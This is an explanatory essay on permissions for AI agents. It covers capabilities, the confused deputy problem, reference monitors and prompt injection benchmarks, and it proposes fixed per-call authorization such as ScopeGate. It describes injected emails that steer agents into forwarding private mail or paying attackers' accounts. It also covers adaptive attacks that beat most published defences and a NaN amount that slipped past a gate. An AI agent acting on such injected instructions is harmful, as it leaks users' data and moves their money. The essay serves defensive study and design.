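# Permissions and capabilities for AI agents whose behaviour is non-deterministic

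## What are permissions and capabilities, and how do AI agents use them?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources, such as files, mailboxes, bank accounts and network connections. A permission is one allowed form of use, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. Operating systems have enforced permissions since people began sharing computers in the 1960s. For most of that time, ordinary programs requested access, and each program's author had decided in advance what it would request and when.

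AI agents do not fit that description well. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model's output can differ between two runs of the same request, and text the agent reads while working can change it, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent will request. It is still possible to limit what the agent gets, and most of the ideas for doing so date from the 1970s and 1980s.

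### One file, two programs

Suppose a firm keeps its budget in a file. A report program needs to read and update the file, while a backup program only needs to read it. An operating system can grant this access in two ways.

One is an access control list. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines it as a list of the principals who have access to an object, where a principal is whoever the system holds accountable for a request. The list is kept with the file. To use the file, a program gives the operating system the file's name and the operation to perform. The operating system identifies the principal making the request and finds its entry in the list. If the backup program requests to write but its entry contains only "read", the operating system refuses.

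The other is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket that needs no further proof once someone presents it. The report program would hold a reference that lets it read and write the budget file, and the backup program would hold one that only lets it read the file. The system doesn't check a list of principals. A third program that knows the file's name but holds no reference to it can't open it.

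Textbooks often draw both arrangements as views of one table, the access matrix. Adding a second file makes the pattern visible:

| | Budget file | Contacts file |
|---|---|---|
| Report program | read, write | none |
| Backup program | read | read |

Each column of the table is an access control list, and each row is the set of capabilities that one program holds. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two designs are not equivalent, because the table leaves out how a program refers to a file and how the entries change over time. Many people had concluded that they were equivalent because the same table describes both.

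They first argue that an access control list points from the file to the people who may use it, so a program needs a separate way to point to the file, usually a name from a shared naming scheme. The name is then separate from the right to use the file. A capability always combines the two, so a program that can point to the file through a capability also has the right to use it.

The second point is that, in practice, the rows of the table are user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. If the firm's accountant starts both the report program and the backup program, both run as the accountant, so the backup program can overwrite the budget after all. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning power a program can use merely by naming a resource, because of the account it runs under. Most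 desktop software works this way, and so does an agent that someone connects to their mailbox with their own login.

The holder of a capability can pass it on, which is convenient but risky. In the object-capability systems that Miller and colleagues favour, the holder can pass it only to a party it already has a reference to, so a designer can confine a program by never giving it a reference to anything outside. To be able to withdraw access later, the holder shares a reference to a small forwarding program instead of the resource itself, then switches the forwarder off when access should end. Most real systems combine capabilities with access lists. In the usual arrangement, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe, people manage access through a list, and the system uses that list to issue temporary capabilities that its lower levels accept.

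### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that most clearly shows what goes wrong when a name and the right to use it are passed separately. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story". It took place about eleven years before the paper was published, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To do that, it needed to write in SYSX no matter who was running it, so the staff gave it a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, its home directory.

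The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

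The user named the file, BILL, but the authority to write to it came from the compiler's license. The user could not have written to BILL directly, and nobody had meant the compiler to write to it either. Each check worked as designed, which is why Hardy found it so hard to say where the bug was.

He considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could refuse just BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the license. Meanwhile, the system's general rule for when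 a program may open a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from its license, and it had no way to state which it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, so the compiler could ask to open a file on the user's authority alone. That would have blocked the write to BILL. But the fix did not generalise, because some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files needed protecting.

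With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. The user passes the compiler a second reference, which it uses to write the debugging output. A user with no capability for BILL can't direct the debugging output there, because the name "(SYSX)BILL" is just a string and gives no access to the file.

Hardy was not neutral, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout. I would not discount his argument for that reason alone, but it does rely on the compiler's own code always picking the right reference for the job, which he could take for granted.

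A program that holds two capabilities is still dangerous if an outsider can get it to use the wrong one. An agent has this weakness whenever its model chooses which capability to use.

### Checking every access

The component that grants or refuses a request is called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a record of what that program's user may do. Anderson (1972) sets out the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The threat his panel had in mind was a malicious user with a legitimate account who can run any program he likes.

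Anderson sets three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof. It must run on every access. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two. His example of failure is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check most of the time the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because the operating system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

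A reference monitor does not prevent the confused deputy problem, in which another party tricks a program into misusing its legitimate power. The term comes from the title of Hardy's paper. Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's request for BILL, and the compiler had permission. A monitor enforces a policy, the rules that determine which requests succeed. If those rules depend only on which program makes the request, the monitor will always approve a bad request from a trusted program.

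Saltzer and Schroeder added eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) identifies four of them in recent defences for agents. Complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, is the same as Anderson's second requirement. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, which helps meet his third.

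Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that no rule allows. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If someone forgets to allow a legitimate action, a user complains and someone fixes it, whereas if the system allows actions by default and someone forgets to forbid a harmful one, nothing seems wrong until an attacker finds the gap. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, which Saltzer and Schroeder justify mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. This is easy to apply to a compiler, which does one job, but harder to apply to an assistant that summarises email in the morning and books flights in the afternoon, because its permissions can't be fitted to a single task.

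Three more of the eight principles matter for agents. Separation of privilege requires two independent keys for one action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. When a person must approve an agent's payment, that approval is the second key. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. Open design requires a mechanism to stay secure even when attackers know how it works.

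### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise recent emails about a project's progress and send the summary to their manager.

1. The software around the model sends it the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of the available tools with the arguments each one takes. Here the tools search for emails, read an email and send one.
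2. The model produces text. The text is either a reply to the user or a tool call, that is, a request to run a named function with stated arguments. A fixed format lets the software tell which it is.
3. If it is a tool call, the software runs the function or refuses to. At this stage of the example, it searches the mailbox.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
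5. The model produces its next output, perhaps a request to read the first email, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final reply.

Costa and colleagues also describe the loop mathematically. The model is a function that takes a list of messages and a set of tools and returns either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function that takes a data store and some arguments and returns a changed store and a result. A planner between the model and the tools takes the latest message and picks one of three actions: query the model, make a tool call, or finish. Their "basic planner" makes every tool call the model requests.

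The model can only request actions on the mailbox. Ordinary software, running with the user's login, does the searching, reading and sending. A natural place for a reference monitor is between the model's request and the function that carries it out, but the basic planner doesn't have one.

The software also joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every email into one long string before the model reads it. Each part has a marker for its role, but the model receives every part as the same kind of input, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it will treat an email as material to summarise rather than as instructions to follow.

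### Variation and steering

An agent can do the wrong thing even when no one is attacking it. A language model usually produces text by sampling: at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software draws one of them. Two runs can diverge at an early fragment and end in different tool calls. Given the same request and the same emails, the assistant might send the summary to the right manager on Monday and to a former manager with a similar name on Tuesday, or it might attach the full correspondence when a paragraph would have been enough. Developers can set the software to take the most probable fragment every time (temperature zero), which removes much of the variation but does not prevent mistakes. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread the user's intention or make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data it sees is trustworthy.

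Attackers can also steer an agent through prompt injection. In an indirect injection, they plant instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the instructions arrive in the user's own message. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent steering, because the most probable next step may be the one the attacker asked for.

Costa and colleagues use the email assistant as their main example. An attacker has sent the user an email that instructs the assistant to drop its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. When the assistant searches for emails about the project, it reads the attacker's email too, and the text becomes part of the conversation. The model may then output a call to the sending tool with the attacker's address as the recipient, and under the basic planner the software sends the email.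 The mail server accepts the message because the user is allowed to write to anyone.

The resemblance to Tymshare is close:

| | Hardy's compiler | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Program with legitimate power | the compiler | the agent |
| Source of that power | the home files license | the user's login |
| Who chose the target | a user who typed a file name | a stranger who wrote an email |
| Harm | lost billing records | a leaked private email |
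| Result of the permission check | approved | approved |

The assistant is more exposed to misuse than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler acted for two parties, both of them legitimate. Its user was entitled to name an output file, and the program had a place to put the name. The assistant acts for one party, but the model may also follow instructions in text from other people. A stranger who writes to the mailbox is entitled only to have the email read. Narisetty and colleagues therefore class prompt injection in an agent with tools as an authorization problem rather than a content problem, because the harm comes from an action that the stranger had no right to cause.

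The difference between variation and steering affects the choice of safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that protection mechanisms are very useful against mistakes, but that a safeguard against mistakes has little value as protection if someone can bypass it deliberately. A developer's instruction to the model to double-check the recipient may well catch some of Tuesday's errors, but an attacker can contradict it in an email. A rule in the surrounding software that lets this task send email only to the manager works against both errors and attacks, since it applies whatever caused the model's request.

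This attack is hard to prevent because the task requires both permissions that the attack uses. The assistant must read private email to write the summary and send email to deliver it, so it cannot do the task if the designer removes either permission. The remaining options are narrower restrictions. The software can check the recipient of each call, give the agent a capability that can send email only to the manager's address, or label the attacker's email as untrusted and restrict what can happen after the model has read it.

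Whether such a measure works depends on what the attacker can do. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the model and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which defence is in place and can keep adjusting the attack, but cannot alter the model or the software that enforces the rules. They doubt that a user's message is trustworthy when the user has pasted a stranger's text into it, because these designs would trust that text as well.

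### How researchers measure defences

Most tests of these defences use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a bank; a travel agency; and the messaging service Slack. Tools in each setting read and change a simulated state, so an email the agent sends appears in the simulated outbox.

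*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which used the benchmark to compare 13 models, describes how a single test runs. Each test pairs a user task, the legitimate request, with an injection task, the attacker's goal. The agent works on the user's request with the tools of that setting, and the attacker's text sits where untrusted text would naturally occur, such as the body of an email. Fixed code then inspects the simulated state to see whether the money moved or the email went out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on another language model as the judge. The same paper describes a control in which the benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of good security.

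This gives an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and a task completion rate, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Neither rate means much alone, since an agent that refuses every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. The 2024 paper counts 629 security cases, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks, probably because it used a later version of the benchmark, so percentages from the two papers may have different denominators. Some papers also count an attack as successful when the model merely requests the harmful action. This penalises defences such as reference monitors, which let the model make the request and then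 refuse the call.

Low attack success rates also need careful interpretation. A rate of 1% on 629 cases is about six successful attacks. If the cases were independent random draws, even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. But the cases are not random draws, and a real attacker can repeat whatever works. Model output also varies, so a single pass through the benchmark is only one sample. Narisetty and colleagues averaged their results over three passes.

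The benchmark measures steering much better than variation. An assistant that gives up and one that sends the summary to the wrong person both fail the user's task, and the completion rate does not distinguish the harmless failure from the harmful one.

Its attacks also have limits. *AgentDojo* called them relatively simple and invited others to add stronger ones. Narisetty and colleagues go further, arguing that a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, though readers tend to take the result as resistance to attackers in general. The alternative is an adaptive attack, which its author designs with knowledge of the defence. No list of cases written before the defence existed can replace it.

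## Why place the limits outside the model?

A developer who wants to stop the email assistant from forwarding private mail to a stranger can change the model and its input, or add checks at the step where the software receives a tool call and either runs or refuses it. On the model side, the developer can train the model to ignore instructions in emails, add a warning to its standing instructions, or filter each message before the model reads it. Narisetty and colleagues call these defences in-band and the checks on tool calls out-of-band. The terms come from telephony, where networks once sent control tones down the same channel as callers' voices. This let people forge the tones, and the industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

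### Code and input in a database

Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by inserting whatever a visitor types as their name into an SQL command. A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by their own command. The database runs that command because nothing in the combined text shows which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

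Parameterised queries solved SQL injection, which filters for malicious input had failed to do. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before the visitor's text goes into the blank, so the text cannot change the command. If a visitor enters SQL in place of a customer's name, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none.

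Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. English has no such grammar. "Please forward this to accounts" may be an order to the reader or a line someone is quoting, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and models follow them wherever they appear in the text. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that current models do not usefully separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so. Someone may yet build a model with two separate channels, but prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query today.

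A model's output is easier to check than its input. A tool call has a fixed format, so ordinary software can compare it with a rule before deciding whether to run it.

### A small probability and a zero

To compare the two kinds of defence, let *x* be everything the model has read so far, let *c* be a particular tool call, and let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the model requests *c* after reading *x*. Without a check, this is also the probability that the call runs.

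Training and warnings lower *p* for the kinds of text developers anticipated, and filters keep some of that text away from the model. But the attacker writes part of *x* and can keep rewriting it until *p* is high. The developer needs *p* to be low for every text an attacker might write, and there are far too many to test.

Let *A* be the set of calls that the policy permits. With a check in front of the tools, *c* runs with probability *p*(*c* | *x*) if it belongs to *A*, and with probability zero otherwise. The zero does not depend on *x* or *p*. If the only emails in *A* are to the manager's address, an email to the attacker's address won't go out, even if the developer changes the temperature setting or replaces the model, or the attacker dictates the model's output word for word.

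This holds only if the check runs on every call and the attacker can't tamper with it, which were two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The attacker must also be unable to influence *A*. For example, if a model reads the attacker's email and then writes the list of permitted recipients, the list may include the attacker.

Placing a limit outside the model does not by itself reduce the chance of a forbidden action to zero. A second language model that judges each tool call is outside the first, but it is also a trained model that an attacker can try to fool, so it too has some probability of failing.

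Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from September 2026 by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They write that "the model is never the control." In one of their cases, a company instructs an agent to show each user only the records that user may see, but someone talks the agent into showing more. They recommend applying the user's own permissions when the software fetches the records, so that the forbidden ones never reach the model. They consider the most critical pattern in agent security to be refusing every tool call that no rule allows.

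### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how high a determined attacker can push *p*. They attacked twelve published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero.

Their automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the scores to produce better candidates. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In another, the team also used the scores to retrain the attacking model. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

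The defences worked in quite different ways. These four were all meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | uses a small classifier to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model again with a neutral request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

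Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the rate for Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Prompt Sandwiching draws the model's attention back to the user's task, so a successful attack presented the harmful action as a required step of that task. Text that imitated messages from the system's operator succeeded against several trained models. Many of the texts that passed the filters looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

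The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it. Nasr and colleagues justify this by saying that they were testing whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Two of the twelve defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the evidence on prompt injection comes from the other ten. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

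Even so, I don't think the original near-zero claims hold, since one working attack refutes a claim of robustness. If anything, automated attacks understate the problem. On a subset of cases where the team compared the two, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The experiments did not include fixed checks on tool calls, and adaptive tests of such checks are still scarce.

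### A hundred attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The security firm Gray Swan measured how much retrying helps against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

If every attempt were an independent draw with a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*. The measured rates are lower:

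| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The next ninety attempts broke about 44% of the cases that had survived the first ten, since (63.0 − 33.6) / (100 − 33.6) is 0.44. Independent attempts would have broken about 99% of them, so the attempts are correlated, probably because the easy targets fall early and leave the hard ones. Later attempts succeed less often, but repeating an attack still helps, partly because the model's own output varies. Anthropic gives this variation as a reason for measuring repeated attempts in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report of test results published with the model.

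It is less clear what the 63.0% covers. Narisetty and colleagues say the three figures come from tests of coding agents with Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. But Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports much lower rates for that test, at 0.3% to 0.7% with one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% with two hundred, depending on whether the model reasons at length before acting. The Decoder attributes the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, describes an Anthropic chart of such results labelled "prompt-injection style attacks". Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark fits that description. It replays attacks that people devised in a competition, and Anthropic reported results both for indirect injections alone and for a mixture that included direct injections and jailbreaks.

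After corrections to the grading, the Opus 4.6 card reports a 16.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 for a hundred indirect attempts, so the 63.0% figure most likely includes attacks by the user. The 16.5% figure is more relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' email. It is much lower, but still high for an agent that can move money.

An attacker can make a hundred attempts by emailing a hundred employees, or by planting the text on a public page that many agents will read. However, Anthropic notes in its card for Claude Opus 5 that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

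### Newer models

Resistance has improved a great deal since then. The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 indirect attacks across 28 scenarios. An attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 3.1% and 20.0%. If attempts were independent, the chances within fifteen would be about 3% and 38%, so attempts are correlated here too. These numbers can't be compared with the 2025 ones because the scenarios and attacks are different. Gray Swan also selected attacks that worked on several models instead of designing new ones against Opus 5, and an attack designed for it might do better.

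In Anthropic's own tests, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, the rate was 0% even after two hundred attempts. It rose to 78.6% for the same model in the same mode when Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker.

A new model can be easier to attack than the last. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that, with safeguards on, 2.09% of single attack attempts succeeded in the coding test, up from 0.43% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic considered this a better trade-off because the new version raised fewer false alarms. That may well be right for most customers, but a routine upgrade would have reduced the protection of a company relying on the model's resistance, while a rule that restricts recipients would have worked as before.

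Opus 5's best result comes from web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic obtained this result with "auto mode" on, which adds detectors that inspect what the tools return and a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model reasoned at length. So even the headline result for model-side progress includes a check on actions, although that check is learned and has no fixed set of permitted actions. By the rule of three, zero out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

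There is less evidence about models from developers other than Anthropic. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers and found that only Anthropic published how attackers' success grows with repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models rarely failed against direct injections but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools and external content, the case that matters most for agents.

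### What the model still has to do

Model-side defences are still worthwhile. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Each attack prevented might otherwise have leaked a mailbox. Most attackers are also less persistent than a research team with a large computing budget. Even Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful, if limited, part of a broader defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

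The model's judgement also matters for calls that the policy permits. Suppose the assistant may send email only to the manager. A stranger might send it a false budget figure, which the assistant copies into the summary and the manager acts on. Even without an attack, the assistant might attach a confidential letter that the manager should not see. The recipient check correctly passes both emails, because both go to the manager. A model that doubts the stranger's figure or leaves out the letter prevents harm that this check cannot. The SANS and AWS rule is sound advice about where to look for a guarantee, but it is not a reason to disregard the model's judgement.

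The guarantee rules out every call outside the permitted set, but the model still chooses among the calls inside it, so the guarantee is more useful when the set is narrower. For the summary task, it is easy to write a set with only one recipient. If the user instead asks the assistant to reply to everyone who wrote about the project, a rule that permits those replies also permits a reply to the attacker, who wrote about the project too.

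## How can fixed rules decide each tool call?

An online shop might give an agent a tool for issuing refunds. The shop can control general access to this tool separately from permission to issue a particular refund, of a certain amount, to a certain account.

Tool exposure is the choice of which tools an agent can call. A developer usually makes this choice once, when setting up the agent. Some papers call tool exposure "capability gating", though it doesn't involve capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references. Per-call authorization checks an individual tool call, including its argument values, before it runs.

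Most agent software also checks the form of each call against the tool's schema, which lists the tool's arguments and the type of value each one takes. This check can reject a refund whose amount is a word instead of a number, but it can't detect that a refund is going to an attacker's account instead of a customer's, because both account numbers are well formed.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway AWS sells that removes from the agent's tool list any tool the rules would always deny, then checks the arguments of every call that passes through it. Hiding tools helps because a model is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. But the refund tool has to stay visible, so the shop still needs to check each refund.

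### What three toolkits do by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic examined whether popular agent software makes that check. The audit covered the public source code of specific versions of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether, once the model has produced a tool call, a rule checks the argument values before the call takes effect and refuses the call if they aren't allowed.

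All of them restrict which tools the agent can call. None checks argument values against a policy by default.

| Software | What limits the agent by default | What happens to the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the developer's list of tools | the software usually checks their form, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | the developer's list of tools | the software passes them to the tool |
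| Stripe Agent Toolkit | a list of allowed actions and the scope of the Stripe access key | the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and currency |

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in LangChain with a simulated shop. The demonstration used fixed text in place of a steered model's output. The text contained a call to send the shop's future earnings to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call, and the simulated account changed. A similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex.

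This is a single-author preprint about defaults. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service, reports no vulnerability in any of the products, and could not inspect what Stripe's own servers check. Developers can add their own checks, and the audit doesn't show how many do.

LangChain's own documentation supports the finding. *Human-in-the-loop* describes an add-on that pauses a tool call until a person approves, edits or rejects it. The developer has to install it and list the tools it covers, and calls to any unlisted tool run without a pause. From version 1.3.3, the developer can also set a condition on argument values, such as pausing only when the agent writes outside one folder.

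Microsoft's *Securing MCP* (April 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, also has no built-in point at which software checks a call against a policy before it runs.

### One payout call through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and decides each call without consulting a model. Suppose a shop's agent can pay the day's takings into the shop's bank account. Someone emails the agent that the bank details have changed, and the model requests a payout of $400 to the new account. ScopeGate makes these checks in order:

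1. **Does the policy list this tool?** It lists the payout tool, so the checks continue. A call to an unlisted tool, or to a misspelt variant of a listed one, would stop here.
2. **Does the policy allow these argument values?** It lists one account, the shop's own. The account from the email isn't on the list, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs. If the model had named the shop's account, the checks would continue.
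3. **Is the amount within the ceiling?** It must be a finite number between zero and a limit that the shop sets, say $1,000. The $400 payout passes.
4. **Is there an idempotency key?** This is an identifier for one operation, which lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The application supplies it, not the model. ScopeGate only checks that the key is present, so the payment service still has to recognise the repeat.
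5. **Otherwise, deny.** A call runs only if it has passed every check. An error at any point also counts as a denial.

These checks permit a payout call only if its tool is listed, each constrained argument has an allowed value, the amount is from 0 up to and including the tool's ceiling, and the call has a key.

ScopeGate denies unlisted tools by default, but in the published algorithm it tests an argument only if the policy contains a list for it. If the shop's administrator lists the payout tool but forgets to restrict the account, every account passes.

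Default deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent tries alternatives when something doesn't work. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, says a coding agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid", so he recommends listing the commands it may run rather than the forbidden ones.

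### Who may write the list of accounts

ScopeGate stops the payout because the email can't change the list of allowed accounts. A list written by the model could include the attacker's account, so Mellafe Zuvic bans model output from the policy at every stage, including when someone drafts the rules in advance, when a session starts and when the software refreshes the rules. The policy must also stay the same for the whole conversation.

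AWS is less strict than Mellafe Zuvic. An administrator can describe the rules in plain English and have a model translate them into a formal policy. Other software then checks that the policy refers to real tools and arguments, and looks for logical errors such as a rule that allows everything or one that can never apply. An attacker who can only send emails to the agent can't influence this process, so Mellafe Zuvic's ban is stricter than necessary to stop that attacker.

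A translated rule, like one written by a person, can still be consistent but wrong. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out to limit refunds to $500 or less, but its rule requires an amount below 500, so the software would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but none of the logical checks that AWS describes would catch it, or a mistake that allowed refunds over the limit.

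### An amount that is not a number

An early prototype of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), the value computer arithmetic produces for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number returns false.

This affects two rules that look equivalent:

| Rule | $400 | $5,000 | NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if the amount is above $1,000 | runs | denied | runs |
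| Allow only if the amount is from $0 to $1,000 | runs | denied | denied |

The prototype used a simple comparison like the one in the top row. NaN is not above $1,000, so the check let it through. The corrected version requires a finite amount within the range, so it rejects NaN. A check that defines what it permits fails closed, because it rejects values its author never considered.

Some published examples are less thorough. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes another gate for tool calls, the Open Agent Passport. Its sample refund rule denies amounts above a limit, and the AWS rule allows amounts below one. Both rules as printed would allow a refund of minus $100, so the refund tool would have to reject it.

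LangChain's add-on can fail open in a different way. After a person reviews a paused call, the software tests the developer's condition again. If the result has changed, for instance because the condition depends on the time of day, the call can run even though the person rejected it. The documentation warns developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

### Zero bypasses, in small tests

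Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls that tried to disguise a forbidden value or tool name, supply the wrong type of data, exploit unusual amounts or omit the idempotency key. None got through, but the same tests had earlier exposed the NaN bug, so this result comes from a program that had already been corrected using them.

In an adaptive test, the language model GLM-5.2 made 40 attempts and received ScopeGate's reason for each denial. Nine attempts were malformed, and two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. It denied the other 29. If the attempts were a random sample, 29 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.098)^29 is about 5%.

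One attacker adjusted each attempt based on the last, so the attempts were not a random sample. A percentage is also an odd measure for a fixed rule, because the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. A flaw like the NaN bug therefore works every time for whoever finds it. The adaptive test mainly shows that one model did not find such a flaw in 40 tries.

ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, five from each of two models. By the same calculation, the true rate of false denials could be as high as 26%.

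There is better evidence that models request such calls. In a simulated payment agent, a message posing as a routine finance update led both GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini to request the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every request. Mellafe Zuvic also summarises a wider test in which an attack presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. On average, 12 low-cost models attempted the action 60% of the time and 15 flagship models 19% of the time. These figures count attempts, not completed harm, and some flagship models had high rates despite the lower average.

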